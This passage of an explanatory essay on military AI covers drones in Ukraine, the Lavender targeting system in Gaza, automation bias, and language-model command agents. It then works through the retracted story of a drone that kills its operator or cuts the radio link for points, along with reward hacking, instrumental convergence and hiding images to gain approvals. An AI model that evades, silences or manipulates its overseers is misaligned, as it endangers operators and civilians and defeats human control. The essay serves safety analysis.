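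Drones of this kind may already be common. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says observers detect dozens of them a day around Zaporizhzhia, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. In Russian-annexed Crimea, Ukraine is also testing weapons that select targets on their own. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said the targets were fuel stores and military equipment, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks.

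Journalists often cite an older case from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones had hunted retreating soldiers there in 2020. It named the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, among weapons able to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 had picked its own target in that battle or killed anyone.

### Why jamming moves the choice on board

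The pilot of an ordinary attack drone receives video from it by radio and sends steering commands back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. The jammer usually stands near the target, so by the end of the flight it is much closer to the drone than the pilot is, and its noise drowns out the commands. The pilot loses control in the last few hundred metres, when steering matters most.

The simplest remedy is to let software steer for that last stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone whose onboard computer takes control for the final 500 metres. The AURA module on Ukraine's Kolibri drones works similarly. Once an operator confirms the attack, the drone homes in on the target even if the link fails, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*.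 A person still picks the target, as with a homing missile. Both armies now use this method routinely, and the Ukrainian defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year.

Jammers can also block satellite navigation, so a drone that travels far needs another way to work out where it is. International Business Times reports in *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone compares its camera images with stored photographs of the ground. This gets the drone to the right area without any radio signal.

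But the link to the pilot may fail long before the target comes into view, so the pilot can't point it out. The developers can program the drone to hit a fixed point, which works for a bridge but not for a lorry that has driven away. Or they can let the software search for a target of the right kind. Once it can do that, the radio becomes a liability because its transmissions help the enemy detect the drone, so the developers may leave the antenna off.

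Each step solves a practical problem, and only the last one takes the choice of target away from people. Jamming doesn't force an army to take that last step, because Russian and Ukrainian crews also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre. The fibre carries video and commands that can't be jammed, though it can snag and limits the drone's range. The last step also relies on automatic target recognition, which Rob Lee, an American analyst of the war, says still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

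Giacomello expected armies to cut the links to their own weapons for fear of hackers. In Ukraine, the enemy often cuts them by jamming. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that once a drone is jammed, only what people did before the launch still counts. The same is true when an army cuts the link itself.

Software can also take over part of the decision while the link is working. The AURA module draws a rectangle around each possible target on the pilot's screen, and its makers say it picks out targets the pilot might otherwise miss. A pilot who attacks only marked targets is choosing among those the software has selected.

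### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army used such lists on a far larger scale in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed intelligence officers for +972 Magazine. The Gospel, which he described in *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023), recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender, the subject of *‘Lavender’* (2024), marks people as possible targets.

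Abraham's sources said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned from data about known members and looked for similar features in everyone else, such as membership of a messaging group with a known militant or frequent changes of phone. Officers set the threshold score above which a person became a target, so they could lengthen the list of targets by lowering the threshold. At its peak the list had about 37,000 names.

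The sources said officers had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct. About two weeks into the war, the army approved using the list without requiring officers to examine the intelligence behind each name. The main check was that the person was a man. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day.

If these figures are accurate, the check could achieve little. An error rate of 10 percent would put about 3,700 people on the list by mistake. Confirming that a target is male catches an error only if the person wrongly listed is a woman, so every man listed by mistake would have passed. A person stayed in the loop in the sense of approving each attack, but the check could not have prevented attacks on those men.

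The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that the attack complied with international law and the army's own rules. It had said earlier that the Gospel's recommendations were meant to match a human analyst's own identifications completely.

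The main disagreement is about whether analysts examined each target independently. Part of the dispute is only about words, since a database that cross-references sources can also produce a ranked list. Abraham relied on six anonymous officers, who may not have seen how every unit worked, but they were describing their own work. The army holds the records that could settle this.

Even on Abraham's account, people made the decisions that most affected how many died. Lavender supplied names, but his sources said that commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and that the army preferred to bomb such men at home because they were easier to find there.

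### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, claimed to have hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* credits AI-assisted systems with helping reach that pace. In March, the head of the command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI tools were helping his staff sift large amounts of data quickly, and that people would always decide what to shoot and when.

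Neither statement shows how many of the targets were proposed by software. An army that has watched another country for decades has a long list of that country's bases and missile sites before a war begins, so the number of strikes on the first day may be due more to years of preparation than to software.

On that first day a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said it had killed more than a hundred people, many of them pupils. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American military inquiry had found U.S. forces responsible. According to the Times, the school building had once been part of the neighbouring naval base, and officers had prepared the strike from outdated data.

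Those preliminary findings did not establish that AI played any part in the strike, though many commentators blamed it. People working from an old map can make this mistake without a computer. Software could also have made it worse by copying an old entry into a new list and giving it a precise-looking score that discouraged anyone from checking. Showing this would require a record of how the school got onto the target list and who, or what, last checked the entry.

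### How many minutes a target gets

The time available to review each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the minutes each works in a day, divided by the number of targets that day. Ten people who do nothing else for eight hours have 4,800 minutes between them.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said that a machine produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas analysts used to produce 50 a year. Central Command claimed 1,000 targets in a day in Iran. Ukraine's Avengers system, which searches video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 1,700 a day, according to The Cipher Brief.

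| | Targets a day | Minutes per target with 10 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2021 | 100 | 48 | 7 |
| Iran, first day | 1,000 | 4.8 | 63 |
| Avengers, maximum | about 1,700 | 2.8 | 108 |

The reviewers in the table are hypothetical, because the armies have not said how many they use. The targets also differ. Avengers finds tanks and guns, most of which nobody will attack that day. An analyst may need only seconds to confirm a tank in an open field, but could need hours for a house with a family in it. If staff reviewed most of the Iranian targets before the war, they had far more than five minutes for each.

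Still, the table shows that an army can carefully review a thousand targets a day if it is willing to assign enough people. At 20 seconds each, one person could review Lavender's 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours, or about ten people working full-time for a year, which is a small number for a large army. If Israeli officers did spend 20 seconds on a name, it was because their commanders wanted targets quickly and did not think a longer check worthwhile.

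The trade-off is different in air defence. Ukraine's Octopus drone intercepts attack drones without needing a person to approve each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented, because people would respond too late. The targets are weapons and decisions have to come in a fraction of a second, so adding reviewers would not help.

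### Why people approve what a machine proposes

More time helps only if reviewers use it to form their own view, and experiments on automation bias suggest that they often don't. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors were free to ignore the advice and had been taught that such systems make mistakes, but they scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the others.

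Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a decision closer to war in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments with more than 500 people in total, participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each with a symbol marking it as friend or enemy. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been friend or enemy. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, but people changed their answers in about two thirds of the cases where it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the same as guessing.

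The task was deliberately hard, and it is sensible for someone who barely saw the picture to defer to a second opinion. But people reviewing targets in a war are often unsure too, and they may be no better able than these volunteers to tell whether the machine's advice is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn found more variation. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, using suggestions from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Training might therefore help, though the Pakistani doctors show that a short course is not enough.

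An older experiment is relevant to the rectangles in the Ukrainian pilot's display. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that alerted them to important events. When the computer missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. People look less carefully for things they expect a machine to point out. A reviewer with a target list might similarly notice what is on the list and miss the school next door.

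None of these experiments tested officers choosing real targets. Such officers have more training and much more at stake than the volunteers did. They also have superiors who want results and colleagues who have already approved hundreds of names, which could make it harder for them to disagree.

### Where these weapons stand on the four degrees

The drones near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia belong at the first degree, like the Harpy. People chose the area and the kind of target, and the software chose the particular object and steered towards it. The Bakhmut drones had a much broader instruction than the Harpy, to destroy anything their software recognised. That made them more dangerous to anyone in the area, but their operators had still set the goal.

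Ukrainian defenders in Zaporizhzhia have acted on the same understanding. Tom's Hardware reports that they have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. The defenders are applying Dennett's test, because they predict what a drone will do from the goal its makers gave it.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that weapons with machine learning can exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. He cites research in which software players invented unexpected tricks in simulated hide-and-seek, after learning by trial and error over a huge number of games with a reward for winning. Software that has learned to recognise propane tanks in pictures has not tried out strategies in this way, so we can learn little about the Zaporizhzhia drone from the comparison. Homeland Security Newswire notes that neither Ukrainian case involved a weapon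 that kept learning in combat. Without such learning, a weapon cannot gradually change whom it classifies as a combatant in the way Totschnig imagined.

Lavender and the Gospel barely reach the first degree, because they only recommend targets. But a source in Abraham's account said that the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers, because the people preparing it used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. Lavender could then have learned to mark people nobody meant to kill, which comes closer to an unintended goal than anything about the drones.

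Listing a rescue worker as a target would be a serious and perhaps deadly error, but if an analyst removed him, Lavender did not look for another way to have him killed. The radar-hunting agent in the valley, by contrast, sent up more decoys whenever they gave it more radars to hit. A system that gathers its own intelligence and directs its own sensors could pursue a mistake like Lavender's in a similar way, since it would also choose where to look for the next name.

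A machine with a wrong goal would not need to resist correction under either of these arrangements. Nobody can send commands to a drone that has no antenna, and an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds will probably not notice that the software has learned the wrong category.

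## Language-model agents in military command

The drones in Ukraine and the target lists in Gaza rely on software built for a single task. The United States now plans to give language-model agents a much wider role in command. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that the features that attract armies to these agents also make human judgement ineffective wherever the agents are used. Davidovic works at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, and released the paper as a preprint in April 2026, without peer review.

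### What is in use and what is planned

In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy with seven priority projects. One, Agent Network, covers AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026). The strategy called for development and experimentation, so it described a plan rather than a system already in service.

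The Department has since launched Agent Network with its commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. According to the Department of War's press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The technology comes from Palantir, whose software underpins the Department's Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a newer firm that makes software for coordinating AI.

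The Department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It also says that testing will continue throughout "development and fielding", so the launch is not evidence that any commander has relied on the agents in combat. The assurance about targets does not cover the choice of which findings reach the commander, which is Davidovic's main worry.

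In a separate effort, the Pentagon offered up to $100 million on 13 January for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch-screen orders into instructions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said troops should be able to use plain language instead of clicking through menus. Defense One (2026) saw the prize as a sign that the military was looking beyond buying drones in bulk, towards giving commanders a way to direct mixed groups of drones from different makers.

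Companies had less than two weeks to enter, and each must pass one round of trials to reach the next. The prize pays for prototypes, so it is evidence of what the Pentagon wants rather than what it has. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed to two technical problems: understanding speech in the noise of battle and turning an order into commands for vehicles. One company, Primordial, says it has already tested voice-operated drones in the field for Army special operators.

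Davidovic's main example of a system that could use a language-model agent is Lattice, the drone maker Anduril's command software. Lattice combines data from thousands of sensors into one picture. It can suggest sending a drone when the data are poor, and pass orders to connected vehicles and weapons. She notes that there is no public evidence that Lattice runs on a language-model agent, and that it is unclear how far any such use has gone in practice. In a blog post a few days later, she wrote more boldly that militaries around the world "are deploying" these agents. The paper's caution fits the evidence better. The dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon revealed wide military use of language models, but a military can use a model to summarise reports for an analyst without letting it run a kill chain.

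### How an agent would carry out an order

In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells an agent that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. The language model first turns this request into a plan, which might be to list the trucks in the area, look up what the hostage was wearing and check which cameras have a view of the road. It then uses its tools, such as database searches and commands to drones, and reads the results. If something blocks a camera's view, the agent can send a drone for another look. It compares what it has found with the order and repeats these steps until it judges that it has an answer.

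Some sensor readings will conflict. A radar might measure a truck's speed as 45 miles per hour while a camera tracker measures 38. Older software could record two trucks, unless a programmer had written a rule for that pair of sensors. A language model with the context that the sensors are following trucks across open country could infer that both readings probably describe one truck, seen from different angles and with different delays.

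Suppose the hostage was wearing blue, and three cameras then pick up a little blue on one truck. How much this should count depends on whether the cameras' errors are assumed to be independent, and the commander may never see that assumption. Say there are ten trucks, each equally likely to carry the hostage, and that a camera picks up blue 60 percent of the time on the right truck and 10 percent of the time on any other. One sighting raises the chance that this is the right truck from 10 percent to 40 percent. Three independent sightings raise it to 96 percent. But if a blue tarpaulin would have fooled all three cameras equally, the second and third sightings add nothing, and the chance stays at 40 percent. A language model's answer depends on the same assumption, though the model may never do this calculation.

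Finally, the agent reports the most likely truck and explains its choice. If its operators have allowed it to act, it might also order a drone to follow the truck.

An agent would appeal to a commander because it could handle questions nobody had foreseen. Programmers can set older systems to raise an alarm when something crosses a perimeter, but a commander cannot tell such a system halfway through an operation that she now cares about a hostage. Davidovic, however, describes what agents should be able to do and reports no trials. *Before It's Too Late*, an essay by Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that such agents do not always produce the same output from the same input, so an agent given the same footage twice might pick out a different truck each time.

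### What moves from the officer to the agent

In Davidovic's view, four features make these agents useful: initiative, interpretation, goal-directedness and dynamic memory. She argues that each moves decisions from people to software.

An agent has initiative, so it decides when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person, whereas in an older system engineers fix those points in advance. An agent might remember that the shade of trees changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle last time, and so go ahead with less confidence or use a different sensor. Davidovic adds that the language model still has to interpret any rules engineers write about when to ask. That is true of a rule such as "ask if the situation is unclear", but engineers can also enforce a rule outside the model so that it doesn't depend on the model's interpretation. For example, they can build a launcher that fires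 only after an officer types in a code.

Interpretation means deciding what the reports show as a whole. A drone might show four vehicles while a patrol describes "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request suggests a different number of trucks. An agent could treat the mismatch as a clue, perhaps that the enemy has hidden some of the trucks, instead of averaging the figures. Hunter and Bowen would call this abduction and expect the agent to do it badly, but the agent would still be doing the interpreting in place of an analyst.

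It may also be hard to find out why the agent reached its conclusion, though a log can show which reports it used. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Agentic Database and Military Command* argues that knowing which data weighed most heavily in a recommendation does not explain the ethical judgement about whether to act on it.

Davidovic illustrates goal-directedness with the order to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", which means controlling the air well enough that the enemy cannot seriously interfere there. An agent could divide this into watching the sector, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, then reorder those tasks as soon as a new aircraft appears on radar. If communications failed, it might drop some tasks and create others. Without the agent, staff officers would set these priorities and the commander could question them.

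Memory changes how the agent interprets new data. For example, it might rate part of the sector as low-threat, then raise the rating six hours later because new radar data resemble the start of an earlier ambush. An officer who doesn't know about the ambush sees different ratings for two situations that look the same to her, and can't easily tell whether the agent used information she lacks or made a mistake.

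Commanders have always left such decisions to subordinates, such as the intelligence officer who decides which reports matter. Investigators can ask that officer about his decision and hold him responsible for it. Nobody can court-martial an agent, and although it can also explain its choice when asked, the explanation may not match the process that led to the choice.

### How an order can drift

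An agent that breaks "air superiority" into smaller tasks is at the second degree of self-direction, because the commander sets the goal and the agent sets the subgoals. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, describe AI shifting from a supportive tool towards an "active executor" that increasingly defines courses of action for its user. A course of action is still only a way to reach the commander's goal, but a badly chosen one can defeat that goal.

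Suppose the commander wants control of sector 7 for two days so that relief flights can land, and the sector borders a neutral country. The agent starts with surveillance. Its radars do not cover the area behind a ridge near the border, so it sends a drone along the ridge. The neutral country's air defence crews notice the drone and point a radar at it. The agent classes the radar as a threat, moves interceptions to the top of its list of priorities and shifts fighters towards the border. The neighbour sends up its own fighters. The agent's memory now contains an example of apparently hostile behaviour by the neighbour, so it may react to a weaker sign of threat next time.

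Each step follows from the words of the order, and the agent has no hidden goal and no hostility toward the neighbour. Yet the commander now faces a confrontation that she would have cancelled the relief flights to avoid. She did not state in her order why she wanted the sector or what she was unwilling to risk for it.

The commander can still correct an agent at the second degree. If she tells it to stay 30 kilometres from the border, it makes a new plan and accepts the gap in its radar coverage. The agent would be at the third degree if closing gaps in coverage had become a goal in its own right, one she never asked for. She could find this out if it kept sending drones to the ridge after the relief flights had ended and she had withdrawn the order.

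Human staffs misread orders too, which is why armies teach commanders to state the purpose of an order as well as the task. Donovan wants the orchestrator to take in effects, constraints, timing and priorities, a list that leaves out purpose. Adding purpose would help in sector 7, because an agent that knew about the relief flights could see that a fight on the border would endanger them. But no commander can write down everything she cares about. An experienced officer would know without being told that he should not provoke a neutral country. A language model has probably read a great deal about such crises, but the commander cannot be sure it will apply what it has read.

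### Would a human decision still count?

Davidovic proposes, as a minimum standard for the kill chain, that human judgement should be among the main things that explain and justify the choice of one target over another. Evidence about the possible targets usually explains most of that choice. She argues that if an AI agent gathers and interprets the evidence, human judgement no longer explains much.

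A critic could answer that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design, test and set up the system. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, for example, describes weapons in development whose operators define a set of targets and a "kill box" in advance. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide every step, but replies that an agent which rewrites its subgoals and draws on a changing memory puts too much distance between those earlier decisions and the result.

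Her reply is convincing for an order as broad as the one about sector 7. It is less convincing for an agent limited to a few actions in a small area, because the people who set those limits can explain most of what happens. She offers no measure of how much distance is too much, and calls this one of the most important questions in the debate.

Memory also limits what developers can prove by testing. If an agent makes no serious mistake in 3,000 independent trials, its developers can be 95 percent confident that it makes one less than about once in 1,000 cases, provided the real cases resemble the trials. But an agent that has spent a month in a war has memories that the tested version did not have, so the figure may no longer apply. Developers could clear its memory before each mission, but that would remove one of the features that made it useful.

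The second defence Davidovic considers is live supervision, which she takes seriously because real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgement. But she thinks an agent handles too much material, too quickly and unpredictably, for a person to follow in real time. A second AI system would have to monitor the agent, and the human would supervise that system. The human would then judge whether the software works properly rather than whether there is a hostage on the truck.

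This is too pessimistic about some kinds of oversight. A supervisor can stop fighters from approaching a border without following every step, and a simple geographical limit needs no second agent to interpret it. But her point holds for evidence that the agent sets aside. Analysts could read a random sample of the discarded reports each day to estimate how often the agent discards something important, but they would probably not find an urgent report in time to use it.

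The third defence, given in the Pentagon's press release, is that a person makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with a story about a prosecutor. A police officer tells her that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder, and that the suspect owns the type of gun the killer used. The officer leaves out that video confirms the suspect's alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent man. She signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

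This is her best reply, and it goes further than the worry about automation bias. More time and more scepticism would help an officer who trusts a machine too readily, but neither helps her weigh a report she never sees. The story also suggests a remedy, because courts have a defence lawyer to look for evidence the prosecutor missed. An army could give a separate team its own access to the raw data and the job of finding reasons against a strike. That might work for a hostage on a truck, where the team could look at the patch of blue for themselves, but doing it for a thousand targets a day would take a great many people.

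These arguments concern who decides, and they would apply even to an agent that had no goal of its own and served its commander perfectly.

### A ban or narrower limits

Davidovic considers two responses for governments. The simpler one is to ban language-model agents from combining battlefield data and managing battles. She rejects this as unrealistic because industry already uses such agents widely, armies use them in some form and defence ministries are paying for more. But she leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world.

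States can ban the military use of a technology that has wide civilian use, as they did with chlorine, which industry uses in enormous quantities. Verification is a bigger obstacle. Inspectors can count missiles, but an agent runs on ordinary servers, and the options it lists could look just like the work of older software or a team of analysts.

Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States advise organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The guidance is about cyber risk, but it mentions defence, and it is hard to reconcile with a plan to use agents in the kill chain.

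Her other option is to stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it can no longer serve as one. She recommends new methods of testing, including attempts to make the agents fail, and controls that no language model interprets. She also wants limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome. Those limits would depend on why people wanted human judgement involved.

This is in tension with her main argument, because if other safeguards can replace human judgement, its absence is a weaker reason to keep agents out of the kill chain. Whether they can depends on what the judgement was for. Better testing could make strikes safer, and a law could name the officer who must answer for an agent's mistakes. But neither would satisfy people who think it violates human dignity for a machine to decide who dies.

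*Agentic AI and International Security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), published in November by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines what these agents can do, the risks they pose to international peace and security, and how governments can strengthen safeguards. A year earlier, UNIDIR held an event on agents with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The foundation's *From intelligence to agency* (2025) describes agents as systems that make decisions "based on internal goals" without human instruction at every step. Like the top level of Adewumi and colleagues' scale, this phrase does not separate useful subgoals from unintended goals, a distinction that any rule based on it would need to make.

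UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said in October 2026 that AI was entering so many military tasks that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control", according to Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*. Asking about each agent separately can make the question more manageable. *Lost in Definition*, a CSIS policy brief, recommends that defence agencies record where each agent sits in a workflow and what authority people have delegated to it. The record for the agent in sector 7 could show that the agent may reorder its surveillance tasks freely but needs an officer's approval for any new subgoal that sends aircraft near a border. The officer would then have had a chance to stop the drone before it reached the ridge.

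## The story of the drone that attacked its operator

The agent in sector 7 would have turned back from the border if its commander had told it to. In the best-known story about military AI, a drone attacks the person who gives it such orders. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story in London in May 2023. It did not come from a real test, though many people thought it did, but its reasoning could still be sound.

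### What Hamilton said and what he withdrew

Hamilton, who was then testing F-16 fighters that could dogfight on their own, warned a Royal Aeronautical Society conference not to rely too much on AI. Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* reported his example, a drone whose job was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each attack. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so it missed out on points whenever the operator refused. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

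The Society published this under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, was already here. The story spread within days through social media and articles such as The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*. On 2 June the Society reported in an added notice that Hamilton had admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had run any such simulation and said his comments had probably been "taken out of context", according to Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023).

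The complaint that Hamilton's remarks were taken out of context is weak, because the Society quoted him as describing how "we" had trained the drone in simulation. The Air Force's denial that it ran such a test is more credible, because nobody has produced evidence of one. However, Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) notes that outsiders cannot check every simulation the Air Force runs. Full Fact also could not find out who had devised the thought experiment.

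Hamilton stood by the reasoning, saying the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. But Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023) that he did not think it could have happened the way Hamilton described it.

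### Ten missile sites and one operator

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and there are ten sites. The operator approves attacks on six, so a drone that obeys scores 60. If it kills the operator first, nobody can forbid attacks on the other four, and it destroys all ten for 100 points. But the designers deduct 50 points for harming the operator, which reduces the total to 50. A drone that chooses whatever scores highest will therefore obey.

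On another day the operator approves only four sites. Obeying now scores 40, while killing the operator still scores 50. The drone attacks the operator, although its software and the penalty have not changed. In general, the drone scores higher by attacking the operator whenever the refused sites are worth more points than the penalty.

| | Operator approves six sites | Operator approves four sites |
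|---|---|---|
| Obey | 60 | 40 |
| Kill the operator (penalty 50) | 50 | 50 |
| Cut the radio link (no penalty) | 100 | 100 |

Testing might not reveal that the drone would attack its operator. Emelia Probasco, a former U.S. Navy officer who studies military AI at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that her first reaction to the story was "this is why we test". But if the operators in the tests approved six or more sites every time, the drone would pass every test. It would attack only an operator cautious enough to refuse most of the targets.

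The designers could protect the operator by raising the penalty for harming them to 101 points, more than the drone can gain from all ten sites. But if the penalty doesn't cover the radio link, the drone could still cut the link so that orders can't reach it, then attack every site. That would score 100 points, more than obeying would unless the operator approves every site. Even if the drone had only ten missiles and had to use one on the tower, it would still score 90.

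Penalizing the drone for destroying the tower would leave it other ways to avoid receiving a refusal. It could fly behind a hill that blocks the signal, or fire in the seconds before the operator answers. The designers would have to anticipate every such method, because the drone would still gain by avoiding refusals and could use any method they missed.

It would be better to stop rewarding the drone for getting around a refusal. Suppose it earns 10 points for destroying an approved site and loses 10 for any other. If the operator has approved six of the ten sites, destroying all ten scores 60 minus 40, or 20, while obeying scores 60. The designers could also build a lock that stops the drone from firing until it receives approval, so that a drone with a dead operator would score nothing.

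Hamilton's operator approved some targets and rejected others. If the drone needed that approval to fire, it had good reason to keep the operator alive. The story works only if the drone may fire when it hears nothing from the operator. The operator must therefore be "on the loop", able to veto a strike, rather than "in the loop", where every strike needs approval.

Even with the lock, the drone could gain by influencing the operator. If it also chooses which pictures to send, it might get eight approvals instead of six by leaving out the picture that shows a school bus beside the launcher. It would then score 80 without disobeying anyone.

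### The wrong score and the useful obstacle

The drone's behaviour has two causes. One is a misspecified goal. In the story, the Air Force wanted the drone to destroy only the sites its operator approved, but the score counted every destroyed site. Real software has exploited such gaps many times. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simulated gardener that lost points for every dry tomato it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another program was supposed to stack a red toy brick on a blue one and earned points for the height of the red brick's top. It stood the red brick on end and let it fall.

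The other cause is an instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for reaching another goal. The drone got no points for killing people or knocking down towers, but silencing the operator allowed it to destroy more sites. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that goals of this kind, which he called "drives", would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless their makers explicitly counteracted them. One example is staying switched on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says of a robot sent for coffee that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so even that simple task gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

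In 2012 Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things increase their chance of reaching a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example from Atari video games, where a program benefits from keeping its character alive whether it is trying to finish the game or is rewarded for curiosity.

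A better score would remove a misspecified goal but might not remove an instrumental one. A drone could have exactly the right goal, to protect the relief flights as its commander wishes. If it calculates that a missile site threatens those flights and that the operator was wrong to refuse the attack, the operator is still an obstacle to that goal.

### What the drone would have to know

The arithmetic applies only if three things are true of the drone. It must be able to plan, or have learned, a sequence in which striking something worth no points lets it score points later. It must connect the refusals with the operator or the tower. And it must have a means of attack, such as a missile that its software allows it to aim at a friendly position.

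No weapon in use in 2023 is known to have met these conditions. The drones in Ukraine fall far short of them too, and a drone without an antenna has no operator whose commands it could cut off. Shanahan's doubts are reasonable if they are about whether a weapon of that time could have reasoned its way to killing its operator.

But a machine can also learn this trick without reasoning or knowing what the tower is for. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions in simulation, often over millions of attempts, and training makes the actions that preceded a high score more likely. Suppose a stray missile hits the tower in one simulated flight, and no more refusals arrive. The score jumps, and training makes the drone a little more likely to hit the tower next time. This can happen only if the simulator includes a tower that missiles can destroy and stops the refusals when it falls.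 If the designer leaves the tower out, the drone can't learn the trick in training, and testers can't discover it in that simulator either.

Paul Scharre, who helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, similarly told DefenseScoop that such learning systems often do surprising things because they take directions literally or exploit a flaw in the reward, and only rarely because they have some higher understanding and turn on their controllers. His favourite example is a bot that learned to play Tetris and paused the game before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. A drone that cut the radio link to its operator could be exploiting its reward in the same way, with much worse results.

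Whether a drone tries to cut the link also depends on how capable it is. Suppose the operator approves six of ten sites, and the drone scores nothing if it tries to cut the link and fails. Trying raises its expected score only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. A clumsy drone would therefore obey, while a more capable one with the same scoring rule would try to cut the link. Years of good behaviour from earlier models would be poor evidence that a more capable model will obey.

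### The off-switch game

Penalties are meant to deter a machine from disobeying. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead propose giving the machine a reason to want correction. They imagine a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is.

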